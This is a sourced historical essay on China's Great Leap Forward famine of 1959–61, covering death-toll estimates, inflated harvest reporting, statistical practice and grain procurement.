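# The Great Leap Forward famine, and whether AI would help a one-party state correct its mistakes

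## The Great Leap Forward and the famine of 1959–1961

The Great Leap Forward was a campaign to rapidly industrialise China and collectivise its farming. Mao Zedong, the chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, launched it in the spring of 1958, and the party leadership dismantled it piece by piece from late 1960. The largest famine in recorded history occurred during the campaign. Most serious estimates of the death toll range from 17 to 36 million, out of a population of about 660 million, and most of the dead were peasants who grew the grain. China was at peace, and it was a net exporter of grain until 1961.

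### The aims of the Leap

China in the 1950s had little capital but plenty of labour, and the Leap was an attempt to substitute labour for capital. *Demographic Consequences of the Great Leap Forward in China's Provinces* (Peng 1987) describes it as China's alternative to the Soviet path of development, in which the party would reorganise the peasantry into very large collectives and mobilise everyone, old and young, to dig irrigation works and make steel. In November 1957, at a meeting of communist parties in Moscow, Mao proposed that China overtake Britain in industrial production within fifteen years. During 1958 planners raised the production targets several times, to levels nobody could have met.

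Because the government gave priority to steel, millions of peasants, usually the strongest workers, left the fields to mine coal and smelt iron in backyard furnaces. Much of the metal was useless. Others moved to the cities for factory jobs. The urban population grew from 99 million in 1957 to 131 million in 1960, and the number of farm workers for every industrial worker dropped from 13.8 to 3.5 in one year. The remaining farm workers were fewer and weaker, and they had to feed many more people who grew no food. Grain output was still about 200 million tons in 1958, but it fell to 12 per cent below its 1956–57 level in 1959 and about 25 per cent below it in each of the next two years.

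### Communes, kitchens and closed exits

In 1956, two years before the Leap, the party began drawing peasants into cooperatives of 100 to 300 families. In 1958 it merged the cooperatives into people's communes, which typically held more than 5,000 households. The commune owned the land, assigned the work and controlled the harvest. Officials in Suiping county, in the central province of Henan, set up the first one in April. The movement sped up after a leadership conference at the resort of Beidaihe in August, and by November, according to official reports, 99 per cent of the rural population had joined. Communes had thus spread across nearly the whole countryside before anyone had tried one for a full farming year. They suited the state's grain collectors, who now dealt with one large unit instead of many households or small collectives.

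The communes set up communal kitchens, or mess halls, which replaced cooking at home. The kitchens were mainly meant to free women from housework so they could work in the fields, and the party also praised them as a step towards a truly communist society. Communes supplied free food, which usually made up 70 to 80 per cent of a member's earnings, under a slogan inviting people to eat as much as they liked. Peasant families had always made the harvest last the year by eating less in the slack winter months and adding vegetables and gourds to the grain, but they had no reason to do this in the communal kitchens. The economist Xue Muqiao estimated that the rural population ate 17.5 million tons more grain than it should have in the first year, almost 9 per cent of the 1958 harvest.

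It is hard to say how many deaths the kitchens caused. Peng points out that nearly all the provinces the *People's Daily* praised for their kitchens later suffered severe mortality. But provinces that were zealous about kitchens were probably zealous about the rest of the Leap too, and other researchers have found that kitchen attendance explains little of why Anhui starved and Jiangxi largely did not. The kitchens more clearly made families vulnerable, because a household that no longer kept its own grain had nothing to fall back on when the kitchen ran out.

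Villagers could not easily buy food either. The state had taken control of the grain trade in 1953 and abolished what was left of the free market soon after the Leap began. Townspeople received a fixed ration at a fixed price regardless of the harvest, while villagers ate what remained after procurement, the compulsory delivery of grain to the state at fixed quotas.

Villagers' other way to escape the famine was to leave, but the law restricted this. A household registration statute of 9 January 1958 tied people to their place of residence and required peasants to have official papers to settle in a city. The mathematician Sun (2016), in *Population Change during China's "Three Years of Hardship" (1959-1961)*, shows that local authorities enforced the statute only gradually, between the second half of 1958 and 1961, which is why so many villagers could take factory jobs in the Leap's first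 two years. People also fled hunger, and Shandong province lost 1.6 million to migration in 1960 alone. Between 1961 and 1963, the government removed some 23 million people from the urban registers and sent them back to the countryside.

### The party and its chain of command

A Leninist party governed China, as it does today. Such a party rules alone, requires its lower levels to obey the higher ones, and allows no organised opposition inside or outside its ranks. Under its decision-making rule, called democratic centralism, members may debate a question until the party decides it, and then everyone must carry out the decision, including those who spoke against it. The minority submits to the majority, and the whole party to its Central Committee. In practice, the higher level also judges whether a subordinate is debating or opposing, and a subordinate who gets this distinction wrong can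 lose a career or worse.

Five levels of party and government matter for the famine. The highest was the centre, the party and government leadership in Beijing. The levels below it were, in descending order, the provinces (a little under thirty, counting autonomous regions and the largest cities), prefectures, counties and communes. Communes were divided into brigades and production teams. At each level, a party committee led by a first secretary outranked the government offices. Party and government officials at every level were called cadres.

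Information went up through the same hierarchy that carried orders down. According to Sun, the rules for the annual population count required townships to report to the county by February, counties to the province by March, and provinces to the responsible ministry in Beijing by April. Harvest figures went through the same officials. Each cadre answered to the level that received the figures, and in 1958 reporting high numbers showed political commitment and was a way to win promotion.

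### Chronology, 1957–1962

Peng and Sun supply most of the dates that follow.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1957 | In Moscow, Mao proposes to overtake Britain in industrial production within fifteen years |
| January 1958 | The household registration statute becomes law |
| Spring 1958 | The party launches the Great Leap Forward; the first commune appears in Henan |
| August–November 1958 | After the Beidaihe conference, communes spread across almost the whole countryside |
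| Late 1958 | Communal kitchens open nationwide; some officials recognise errors, and the centre makes minor corrections |
| July–August 1959 | At the Lushan conference Mao turns on the defence minister, Marshal Peng Dehuai, who had criticised the Leap; the campaign intensifies |
| 1959 | Death rates rise above normal in every province with usable records |
| 1960 | The official national death rate peaks at 25.4 per thousand, against 10.8 in 1957 |
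| September 1960 | The centre sets out a policy of "adjustment" |
| 1961 | China becomes a net importer of grain; in the middle of the year the centre decides to cut the urban population by 20 million within three years; late in the year officials begin to apply the adjustment in earnest |
| January 1962 | The leadership reviews the Leap at a conference of seven thousand cadres in Beijing |

### Counting the dead

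Nobody counted famine victims as such. Demographers work instead with excess deaths, the deaths above the number that normal death rates would have produced. For any one year the sum is simple:

excess deaths = average population × (death rate that year − baseline death rate)

In 1960 the average registered population was about 667 million and the official death rate was 25.4 per thousand. Peng uses the average death rate for 1956 and 1957, 11.1 per thousand, as the baseline. The difference of 14.3 per thousand amounts to about 9.5 million excess deaths in 1960. The same calculation for each year from 1958 to 1961 gives a total of roughly 14.5 million.

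That figure is too low because the official register missed many deaths. Several demographers have compared the register with the 1953 and 1964 censuses and concluded that it recorded only about 64 per cent of deaths in the crisis years. If it missed the same share in normal years, dividing by 0.64 raises the figure from 14.5 million to about 23 million. The true number is higher if registration got worse as the famine spread, and lower if it improved. Much of the dispute over the death toll is about whether and how registration changed during the famine.

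Estimates of the death toll also depend on what death rate is treated as normal. Mortality had been falling fast before the Leap, so researchers can either hold the normal rate at its 1957 level or assume it would have kept falling. In a population the size of China's, changing this baseline by one death per thousand people per year for four years changes the total by more than 2.5 million.

Hunger, separation and postponed marriage cut fertility almost in half by 1961. Peng puts the births lost or postponed at about 25 million, and Hill (1988), in *Demographic Trends in China from 1950 to 1982*, puts them at 33 million. Some authors add these births to the deaths to arrive at a "population loss" of 60 or 70 million, which readers easily mistake for a death toll. Many of the births were only delayed, and the largest baby boom in the history of the People's Republic followed in 1963.

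In 1981 the American demographer Ansley Coale made the first well-known estimate, 16.5 million deaths, from the limited official statistics then available. China held a census in 1982, then surveyed more than 300,000 women about every child they had borne, and by 1984 had released its annual birth and death rates for every year since 1949. With these data, researchers no longer had to trust the register's totals. They could calculate the deaths between two censuses by comparing the number of births each year, taken from the survey, with the number of people still alive at each census. They used the register mainly to spread adult deaths over the years.

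Coale (1984), in *Rapid Population Change in China, 1952-1982*, used this material to produce a new estimate of around 27 million deaths. *Famine in China, 1958-61* (1984), by Basil Ashton and three colleagues, estimated almost 30 million. Hill, one of the three, also arrived at almost 30 million. In his reconstruction, the death rate rose from 19 per thousand in 1957–58 to nearly 33 two years later, both far above the official rates. Judith Banister's 1987 study, which drew on the same censuses and survey, is usually cited for a figure of 30 million, although the historian Garnaut (2014), in *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine*, gives her figure as around 27 million. Peng added up the death records of fourteen provinces and scaled the total to the whole country, arriving at 23 million, but warned that this estimate was very rough.

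The higher counts come mostly from historians and journalists who worked in archives. Yang Jisheng, a retired reporter for the state news agency Xinhua, estimated 36 million deaths in *Tombstone* (2008), relying on estimates that Chinese scholars had made partly from local records. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda thinks this is perhaps ten million too high, since it fits poorly with the fertility survey. In *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), Frank Dikötter used provincial and county party files to argue for at least 45 million deaths, including some 2.5 million people whom cadres beat or tortured to death. Those files are invaluable for learning how people died, but they are a weaker basis for a national total because they are not a statistical sample. Critics have also objected that data on the population by age do not support Dikötter's figure.

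### The count of 3.5 million

At the low end, a few Chinese authors put the toll at around 3.5 million. Sun makes the fullest case, starting from a real discrepancy in the Chinese population register. In a country with hardly any emigration, the population should change each year by births minus deaths. But the recorded population grew by about 12 million more than that between 1956 and 1959, and fell short by 26 million between 1960 and 1964. Sun attributes both gaps to how migrants were registered. Villagers who moved to the cities stayed on the register at home, so they were counted twice. When the government sent them back, it removed the duplicates, but millions of returning migrants failed to register again, so in Sun's account the missing 26 million were still alive.

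Sun's second step lowers the death count for 1959–61. Sun estimates that 7.5 million deaths between 1953 and 1958 went unrecorded, and that clerks entered 6.75 million of them during 1959–61, when the new registration law came into force. Sun subtracts these from the 36 million deaths registered in the three years, compares the rest with a corrected death rate for 1957, and arrives at 3.66 million excess deaths.

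Demographers had noticed the oddity by 1988, when Hill described it and took it as a reason to distrust the register. Garnaut adds that the yearly population totals seem to have started as growth assumptions in the economic plan, which officials then adjusted only as far as the plan allowed. Sun is therefore explaining a gap between two of the least reliable series in the evidence, and the main estimates of the 1980s do not depend on that gap.

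Sun's low total depends mostly on the second step, the transfer of 6.75 million deaths. Without it, Sun's method would give about 10.4 million. The transfer is an inference, and it is paired with the assumption that the register recorded every death during the famine, although the censuses suggest that it missed about a third. The provincial records also count against Sun's total. Sichuan alone registered 7.5 million excess deaths between 1958 and 1962, before any correction for unregistered deaths, which is twice Sun's total for all of China. Late registration cannot explain so large a surplus in a province with about a tenth of the population.

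Other evidence does not depend on the register. Zhao and Reimondos (2012), in *The Demography of China's 1958-61 Famine*, used the 1982 survey and a second one from 1988, in which interviewers asked nearly half a million women about their pregnancies and the fate of their children. Child mortality rose sharply in the famine years, and marriages and births fell. Such surveys have a bias, since they reach only women who lived into the 1980s, but double registration cannot affect them. Even Yang Songlin, who like Sun defends a toll of about 3.5 million, noted that the 1964 census recorded fewer people over sixty-five than the 1953 census, and far fewer in the provinces where the famine was worst.

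Sun calls the work preliminary and its figure inexact. It nevertheless had official favour. In 2013 a journal of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences printed an article in which Sun dismissed the figure of 30 million deaths as a "massive rumour". Garnaut says that Sun's work, like climate scepticism, makes a settled finding look like one of two opinions.

That leaves about 23 to 30 million deaths as the best-supported range. The lowest estimate that specialists take seriously is 17 million, by the demographer Jiang Zhenghua. Later work still tends to use the upper end of the range. *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?*, a comparison of five famines, uses 30 million as the most common figure but notes that scholars still contest it.

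Death rates varied enormously between provinces under the same party, laws and campaign. In Anhui the official rate rose from 9 per thousand in 1957 to almost 69 in 1960, and in Sichuan from 12 to 54. In Heilongjiang, in the far north-east, it was only about 2 per cent above normal in 1960.

### Corrective feedback

All kinds of governments adopt bad policies, but the Leap was unusual in how long it continued after it began killing people. Some officials saw errors by late 1958, and in 1959 deaths were above normal in every province with usable records. Yet the central leadership didn't announce an adjustment until September 1960, and serious implementation began only in late 1961.

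Corrective feedback is the whole path from noticing that a policy does harm to changing it. It has five steps:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. A report of it reaches the top.
3. The top believes the report.
4. The top is willing to change course.
5. Officials carry out the change.

A failure at any one of the five steps is enough to keep a harmful policy going, and the remedy depends on which step failed. Better statistics may help if leaders are unaware of the harm, but they do little if leaders know and refuse to change course. The following sections cover which steps failed in China, beginning with the harvest figures that cadres sent to Beijing in 1958.

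## How officials came to report harvests that did not exist

Chinese officials recorded a grain harvest of about 195 million tons for 1957, a figure that researchers still use. For 1958, the state news agency Xinhua announced 425 million tons, although peasants had gathered about 200 million. Largely the same cadres supplied both figures, but in the year between they had seen cautious colleagues punished and those who exaggerated rewarded.

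### Signals from above

In the spring of 1957 the party invited intellectuals to criticise its work, and in June it began the Anti-Rightist campaign against those who had done so. It branded hundreds of thousands of people "rightists", and many of them lost their posts or went to labour camps. According to *大躍進中的糧食問題* ("The grain problem in the Great Leap Forward"), the party also held a "great debate" in the villages on right and wrong in grain policy, while newspapers declared that to oppose the state grain monopoly was to oppose socialism. It was now politically dangerous for a village cadre to say that people had too little to eat.

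The premier, Zhou Enlai, and the party's leading economic planner, Chen Yun, had resisted Mao's plans for faster industrialisation, and Zhou had argued with him about the pace in 1956. At conferences in 1958, Mao attacked both men for "rightist conservatism" until they confessed their mistakes in front of the other leaders. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) treats this as the turning point, after which every official had to follow Mao closely or be punished.

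Provincial leaders got the same message. Pan Fusheng, the first secretary of Henan, lost his post for being cautious, and his successor made Henan the showpiece of the Leap. Ke Qingshi, the first secretary of Shanghai and a loud supporter of Mao, rose to the Politburo, the party's top committee. So did Li Jingquan of Sichuan, who had pleased Mao by sending more grain out of his province than anyone else. Dong Fu recounts in *麦苗青菜花黄* that superiors in Sichuan dealt harshly with anyone who reported a fall in output or a shortage of food.

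### The contest in record yields

Mao encouraged provinces, counties and townships to compete with each other, and in the summer of 1958 they competed over yields. The first famous record came from Suiping county in Henan, home of the first commune. Cadres there had named their collective farm after Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, and newspapers began to call each new record a "sputnik".

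Chinese officials measured yields in jin per mu. A jin is half a kilogram and a mu is about a fifteenth of a hectare, so 1,000 jin per mu is 7.5 tons per hectare. The real harvest of 1958 averaged roughly 1.6 tons per hectare, or 208 jin per mu, across the 128 million hectares sown with grain. Good land might yield twice that. Fan and colleagues list the records below; the last two columns are calculated using the conversion above.

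| Date, 1958 | Crop and province | Jin per mu | Tons per hectare | Multiple of the real average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Wheat, Henan | 2,015 | 15 | 10 |
| 18 June | Wheat, Hubei | 4,353 | 33 | 21 |
| 30 June | Wheat, Hebei | 5,103 | 38 | 24 |
| 12 July | Rice, Fujian | 3,275 | 25 | 16 |
| 5 September | Rice, Guangdong | 60,437 | 453 | 290 |
| 22 September | Wheat, Qinghai | 8,585 | 64 | 41 |

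In a Chinese magazine essay, Wu (2009) gives the first record as 2,105 jin, so two digits were probably transposed in one of the accounts. The difference is trivial beside the Guangdong claim, which amounts to 45 kilograms of rice per square metre of field. Cadres in some places dug up ripe plants from many fields and packed them into one so that they had something to show visitors.

These claims about single plots need not have distorted the national total, but they put pressure on other officials to exaggerate. A county secretary could hardly report an average of 200 jin when a neighbour had just announced 5,000. Some of the pressure also came from villagers. In a review of two histories of the famine for the London Review of Books, the political scientist James C. Scott cites the historian Gail Hershatter's interviews with women in four Shaanxi villages. People there expected electric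 light and multi-storey houses within a few years, and even neighbours could see an accurate crop report as a failure to work towards them.

### What the provinces reported

By the end of the year, the exaggeration had reached the provincial totals. Fan and colleagues compared the 1958 output that 22 provinces reported to the central government with the figures in later compilations and found that all 22 had over-reported.

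| Province | Over-reporting (%) | Province | Over-reporting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 307.8 | Fujian | 98.7 |
| Yunnan | 214.8 | Guangxi | 95.7 |
| Gansu | 195.0 | Ningxia | 94.3 |
| Guangdong | 192.1 | Qinghai | 87.7 |
| Henan | 177.5 | Hunan | 83.3 |
| Hebei | 168.6 | Guizhou | 71.4 |
| Anhui | 154.2 | Shanxi | 62.3 |
| Hubei | 128.0 | Jiangxi | 50.9 |
| Zhejiang | 102.8 | Inner Mongolia | 39.5 |
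| Jiangsu | 102.7 | Shaanxi | 31.0 |
| Sichuan | 100.4 | Jilin | 13.4 |

A figure of 100 per cent means the province reported twice its real harvest, and half of the provinces exaggerated by more than that. Jilin, which exaggerated least, was an industrial province where officials' careers depended less on grain. The "real" figures are later official reconstructions, but no plausible error in them would eliminate gaps this large.

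The ranking matches the later death rates only loosely. Anhui is high on both lists, but Sichuan and Guizhou, which were among the worst-hit provinces, are in the middle of the ranking or lower. False figures did harm through the amount of grain the state then demanded, which also depended on other things.

The central leaders knew that cadres exaggerated in these reports, and they tried to allow for it. On 16 November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, sent Mao an estimate of the year's harvest that explicitly subtracted local exaggeration. His cautious figure was 425 million tons, which Xinhua later announced. He guaranteed at least 375 million tons, which was still nearly double the real harvest.

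Mao had already begun to plan for a surplus. On a tour of Hebei in August he asked how one county could eat so much grain, and suggested that peasants could plant less in future and work half days. Later in the year he proposed sowing a third of the farmland, planting another third with flowers and leaving the rest fallow. Officials never carried this out in full, but the area under grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959, while yields were also falling. It is hard to see why a government would plant less grain unless it believed in the surplus, whatever it knew later about the famine.

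### Why nobody could check the figures

In principle, China had a large organisation for checking harvest reports. The State Statistics Bureau, with about 650 staff in Beijing, headed a system that employed as many as 200,000 cadres by 1956. It preferred to count everything. About 750,000 village cooperatives filled in forms, and the totals were passed up the hierarchy to Beijing. *Accepting difference, seeking common ground* (Ghosh, 2016), a study of the period's statisticians, describes offices at every level complaining of more paperwork than they could process. In an essay excerpted in Mind Matters' *What Happened When 1950s China Dreamed of “Total Information”?* (2020), Ghosh quotes a phrase from the time describing the reports as useless at the moment of creation.

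Agriculture was the weakest part of the statistical system. The bureau valued punctual reports over correct ones, and it let offices estimate what they had not yet counted. Ghosh explained in an interview with Mark Frazier of the India China Institute that village figures were often fairly good, but each level above added its own estimates, which increased the error. Where a full count was impossible, as with crop yields, statisticians picked a village or field they considered typical and scaled up the result. Nobody could tell how far wrong such an estimate might be, because the error depended on who had chosen the village or field and why.

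Random sampling avoids this problem. Surveyors draw fields by lot, cut and weigh the crop on each, and use the average. Because the fields are chosen at random, the variation in their yields shows how large the error is likely to be. The method also makes cheating harder, as long as local cadres don't learn in advance which fields were drawn. In the 1950s the leading practitioners were in India, where the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis had shown that a sample survey of acceptable precision cost about a tenth as much as a full count.

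China's statisticians had rejected methods based on chance on doctrinal grounds. *The Mean-ness of Statistics* (Ghosh, 2022) describes their argument, which came from the Soviet Union. They held that Marx had established the stages through which society passes, so its course was neither random nor uncertain. They concluded that probability belonged in mathematics departments and was unsuitable for studying society.

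By 1956 the failures of counting everything had weakened this conviction. Zhou Enlai visited Mahalanobis's institute in Calcutta in December and refused to leave the survey unit until the staff had answered his questions. Wang Sihua, a deputy director of the bureau, spent a month there and returned urging random surveys across the country. In the summer of 1957 Mahalanobis lectured in Beijing to audiences of up to three hundred. He told the vice-premiers that four or five thousand staff could give them a picture of the national economy within four to eight weeks. In the south, officials assured him that their surveys of typical fields were accurate to within 2 per cent. He didn't believe them, because the Soviet error was about 15 per cent and the American about 12.

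Mahalanobis arrived in the month the Anti-Rightist campaign began. At the national statistical conference that September, Wang insisted that nobody was abandoning the Soviet example, but conceded that hand-picked samples could also be scientific under the right party guidance. In August 1958, at a meeting in the town of Baoding, officials repudiated the previous seven years of statistical work and called for a Great Leap Forward in statistics. They reasoned that because the communes now ran production and consumption, statisticians could simply ask them for figures. The bureau replaced both full counts and samples with close studies of model cases, following the approach of Mao's 1927 report on the peasants of Hunan. Two young statisticians whom Beijing had sent to India for a year returned early in 1959 with a long set of recommendations. They had to cut these down to a short report, which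 their superiors read and put aside.

Ghosh is surely right that these changes made it harder for the state to see how hungry the countryside was in 1959 and 1960. It is less clear that random sampling would have saved the figures in 1958. The old method, though flawed, had produced a usable harvest total only a year before, and Mahalanobis himself thought China's planning data better than India's. Surveyors would also have had to work under the same county secretaries as everyone else. The bureau had no field offices of its own and relied on local bureaus that belonged to the local governments. Given this weak position, its director, Xue Muqiao, advised the provincial bureau chiefs to report whatever figures their provincial leaders wanted and to keep the real ones in case the centre ever asked, according to his memoirs. A retired official has an obvious motive for remembering that he kept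 the truth safe, but this is still a remarkable admission from a chief statistician, and it suggests that some provinces had two sets of books.

Other governments can recognise a bad harvest from rising grain prices, even without statistics, but China no longer had a free grain market where prices could rise. The party also controlled the newspapers, which could otherwise have sent reporters to check the record fields, and filled them with claims of record harvests, known as "sputniks". On 1 July, the official English-language weekly Peking Review (1958) carried an item headed "Twice as Much Food". Mao and other leaders travelled, but local cadres prepared their routes in advance.

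### Qian Xuesen's arithmetic

According to many Chinese accounts, Mao, a farmer's son, doubted the record yields until the scientist Qian Xuesen convinced him. Qian had been a leading rocket engineer in California before the United States deported him in 1955, and by 1958 he was the most famous scientist in China. In June of that year, a few days after the first wheat records, he published an article arguing that far higher yields were possible.

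Qian gave his fullest calculation in a second article, which Wu quotes. The sunlight that falls on one mu in a year carries enough energy to make about 940,000 jin of carbohydrate. Qian assumed that plants could use at most a sixth of it, which leaves about 156,000 jin. Half of the plant is grain, which brings the figure to 78,000. Taking off a quarter for cloudy days gives 58,500, and taking a third off that because crops grow only in the warm season gives 39,000 jin per mu.

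The energy figure is reasonable, but the one-sixth figure is far too high. Crops in a field store about 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches them, and with that value the same sum gives about 2,300 jin. Even this is a maximum for ideal conditions and doesn't show what peasants in Henan were actually harvesting. The physicist Fang Lizhi later called the calculation completely wrong and said that nobody in China had had the authority or the freedom to say so. Qian knew the risks of dissent, because in July 1957 he had denounced a fellow scientist and former friend in the *People's Daily* as a liar and a political schemer.

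The best evidence that the article influenced Mao is his own account. On 11 July 1959, he explained to his secretary Li Rui and others how his thinking had run wild the year before, and mentioned the party congress session of May 1958, the stream of victory reports, and Qian's article. Li Rui later wrote that Mao had believed Qian, and the party historian Luo Pinghan holds that Mao only half believed the record harvests until he read Qian's article. Fang and the historian of science Xu Liangying also thought the article had done great harm, though neither was in a position to observe Mao.

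Qian's articles can explain only so much, because Mao had humbled Zhou and Chen, launched the Leap and started the contest before Qian published anything. Wu argues that the articles pushed the records from thousands of jin into tens of thousands, but the rice record was still only 3,275 jin nearly a month after the first article appeared. When Mao named Qian, he was also explaining an embarrassment, and it suited him to share it with a scientist. Iris Chang, Qian's American biographer, concluded that his responsibility would never be easy to settle. The Beijing edition of her book dropped almost the whole chapter, which Hua and Wang translated in full in *历史研究遭遇政治规矩* (2021). Most likely, Qian gave Mao a respectable reason to believe what he already wanted to.

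False numbers from the time have continued to be repeated as fact. In July 1958 the Ministry of Agriculture announced that the summer harvest had risen by 69 per cent. Chang presents this increase as fact, then a few pages later lists it among the year's mythical figures.

### A model of yes men

The economist Canice Prendergast modelled this kind of reporting in "A Theory of 'Yes Men'" (1993). In the model, a superior cannot directly check what a subordinate tells him, so he judges the subordinate by comparing the report with his own opinion. The subordinate therefore moves the report towards what he thinks the superior believes.

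Suppose a cadre measures a yield of 200 jin per mu, but his superior believes it is 600. To look competent and loyal, the cadre reports 400, halfway between the two. If the superior knows that the cadre reports the average of the two numbers, he can work out from the 400 that the cadre measured 200.

The superior still loses some information, because the cadre has to guess what he believes. A cadre who guesses 500 reports 350, and the superior works back to 100. A cadre who guesses 700 reports 450, and the superior works back to 300. His estimates are right on average, but each is off by 100. As Fan and colleagues summarise Prendergast's result, flattery makes information poorer but does not push a rational superior's decisions in any particular direction.

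In China it pushed them a long way in one direction, which Fan and colleagues attribute to Mao's wishful thinking. He knew that cadres exaggerated but underestimated how much, and he thought some boasting was good for morale. In the example, a superior who thinks that cadres go only a quarter of the way towards his opinion will read the report of 400 as a measurement of 333, which is two-thirds too high. Tan's national estimate of 425 million tons has the same fault.

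Even a clear-headed ruler would have struggled to correct the reports, because the amount of exaggeration varied enormously between provinces. If Tan had halved every report, he would have got Sichuan almost exactly right, but his figure for Shandong would have been twice the real harvest and his figure for Jilin more than 40 per cent too low. A standard discount also penalises officials who report honestly, and gives cadres who expect it more reason to exaggerate.

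Mao at times urged cadres to speak frankly, praised some who did when his own leadership was not at stake, and complained that people would not tell him the truth. His propaganda chief compared the problem to calling out on the Circular Mound Altar at the Temple of Heaven in Beijing, where a person hears his own voice echo from every side.

### Hidden grain

County secretaries gained from reporting large harvests, but production teams lived on the grain left after procurement, so peasants and the cadres closest to them had good reason to declare less than they had. They hid grain and under-reported the land they farmed. This had been a sensible precaution before the Leap, and once the inflated quotas arrived it could determine whether a village survived.

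Mao also knew about this habit and gave it far too much weight. When deliveries from the 1958 harvest fell short, he still believed the harvest had been a bumper one and concluded that villages across the country were falsifying their output and keeping grain back. Party organs declared that people were faking hunger. Cadres went from village to village in campaigns against "concealing output" and "dividing it privately", detaining and beating people who did not hand over grain, many of whom had none.

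Inflated harvest figures became almost impossible to disprove, because officials who were sure that the harvest had been enormous took an empty granary as evidence of theft rather than of a poor harvest. The emptier the granary, the more grain they thought had been stolen. The reports were also harder to correct because some lies overstated the harvest and others understated it. A reader in Beijing who knew of both could not be sure whether to adjust a given figure down or up.

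The searches were more thorough in some places than in others. Officials cared most about rice, wheat and millet, which are valuable for their weight and easy to store and transport, so communes that grew turnips and sweet potatoes came under less scrutiny. Scott also cites the historian Chen Yixin's comparison of three villages in Anhui. Fewer people died where the cadres in charge had close ties to the villagers and helped to hide grain and land. Cadres from outside were more likely to hand over everything their superiors asked for.

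## How grain procurement turned a poor harvest into mass death

Planners set grain quotas before anyone could know the size of the harvest, and cadres searched villages for hidden grain to fill them. Grain output fell by about 15 per cent in 1959, but the state collected 14.5 per cent more grain than in 1958, according to Fan and colleagues. Village stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring.

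### How the quotas worked

Under the state grain monopoly, peasants could keep grain for food, seed and animal feed but had to sell the rest at official prices. Local governments decided how much peasants had to sell, and peasants complained that the amounts were arbitrary. In 1955 the central government responded by fixing quotas for three years. Officials estimated a normal yield for each piece of land from past harvests and set the quota as a share of it. Peasants who grew more did not have to sell more. In 1958 the government dropped these norms and based quotas on the coming year's expected harvest, just as cadres began to promise record yields.

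*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes the yearly procurement cycle. At the start of the year, the central government set a grain target for each province. The provincial first secretary divided it among the prefectures, which divided their shares among the counties. Collectors took the grain in October and November, after the autumn harvest. Officials began measuring the harvest only after that, and they often needed more than a year to settle on a figure. Early in 1959, planners therefore had no verified figure for the 1958 harvest and had to start from the 1957 figure and add the growth they expected.

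News of a bad harvest was unlikely to reach the planners in time for them to change a quota. Most villages had no telephone or telegraph, and the Anti-Rightist campaign had removed many statisticians. Nearly all procurement decisions went to the Politburo's Standing Committee, which had about seven members, and Mao cut its meetings from twice a week to six times a year.

Fixed quotas also had an advantage for Beijing, which knew far less about local harvests than local leaders did. If quotas had depended on those leaders' reports, they could have kept more grain by understating the harvest. A fixed quota removed that incentive, but it also meant that a county whose harvest had failed owed as much as in a good year.

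Villagers handed over grain they needed, partly because they feared punishment. Some also trusted the government to refill the local grain stores, because it had promised to end famine and had sent food during earlier shortages.

### How much food the villages kept

Meng and colleagues calculated how much grain remained in the countryside after procurement. Their sample covers 19 of the 24 provinces, counting Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin. In the table, the share procured excludes grain the state later sold back to the villages.

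| Harvest | Output (million tons) | Share procured (%) | Left per villager (kg a year) | Left per villager (calories a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 133 | 15 | 285 | 2,802 |
| 1958 | 142 | 19 | 289 | 2,842 |
| 1959 | 123 | 24 | 237 | 2,329 |
| 1960 | 106 | 19 | 221 | 2,168 |
| 1961 | 101 | 16 | 212 | 2,080 |
| 1962 | 115 | 15 | 234 | 2,301 |

An average villager needed an estimated 804 calories a day to stay alive. By that measure, the villages kept almost three times what they needed from the 1959 harvest, yet millions of villagers starved in 1960.

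The figure of 804 calories rests on several assumptions. Meng and colleagues took the calories that the US Department of Agriculture recommends for very active people of each age and sex, and averaged them using the age and sex breakdown of China's 1953 census. This gave 1,871 calories per person. They then assumed that a man could survive on 900 calories, 43 per cent of the recommended amount for men of working age, and applied the same percentage to everyone, which gives about 804.

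They call 900 calories an extreme upper bound, but it is probably too low, since few men could do farm work all winter on that much. In the Minnesota Starvation Experiment of 1944–45, which they cite, volunteers ate about 1,570 calories a day for six months and lost around a quarter of their weight.

The estimate of the food supply is also too generous. It counts every kilogram left in the village as food, without deducting seed, animal feed or the husks lost in milling. If these took a third of the grain, the average for 1959 would fall from 2,329 calories to about 1,550. Villages as a whole may have had little to spare, in which case even moderate inequality between them could have killed people.

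Errors in the official data matter less. The production figures were revised after Mao's death, when statisticians had less reason to make the Leap look successful. The average would have fallen to 804 calories only if the state had taken 73 per cent of the 1959 harvest instead of 24 per cent. If the whole country had delivered 27 per cent, the highest rate of any province in the sample that year, villagers would still have kept 2,229 calories.

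The table contains better evidence that average supplies can't explain the famine. Villagers kept less grain per person from the 1960 and 1961 harvests than from the 1959 harvest, but far fewer of them died in 1961 and 1962 than in 1960. Any error in the threshold would affect all these years equally. Deaths fell partly because villagers could again grow some of their own food after 1960, but the distribution of grain between villages must also have been much worse in 1959.

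### Starvation on the best land

In China in 1960, death rates were higher where the land was more productive. In a market economy, by contrast, a famine usually hits hardest where people grow or earn least. During the Bengal famine of 1943, for example, rural labourers starved because they could not afford food from places with a surplus.

Meng and colleagues found almost no link between grain output per person and provincial death rates in normal years. After the 1959 harvest, a province that grew twice as much grain per person as another had about 21 per cent more deaths, allowing for population and the size of its cities. The link was weak and uncertain for the 1958 harvest and had disappeared by the 1960 harvest, when the government was beginning to react.

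This pattern could be an illusion if the worst-hit provinces had also exaggerated their harvests most. Meng and colleagues therefore estimated the harvests without using the Leap's production figures. They used data from 1949–57 and 1962–82 to work out how grain output depended on temperature, rainfall, soil, land area and rural population, then applied the formula to the conditions of 1958–60. The formula accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in output in the years used to derive it.

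Such a formula ignores crops that rotted because the workers were making steel, so it overstates the harvest wherever the Leap did the most damage. This error matters little here because productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous than others. They had lower attendance at communal kitchens and had purged a smaller share of their people in 1957.

The 1990 census allowed a check that did not rely on records from the time. Famine kills infants and prevents births, so a badly hit county should have few survivors born in the famine years. In the average county, the groups born in 1959 and 1960 were about 71 per cent as large as those born between 1954 and 1957. In the worst county they were 14 per cent as large, while about one county in nine had no reduction.

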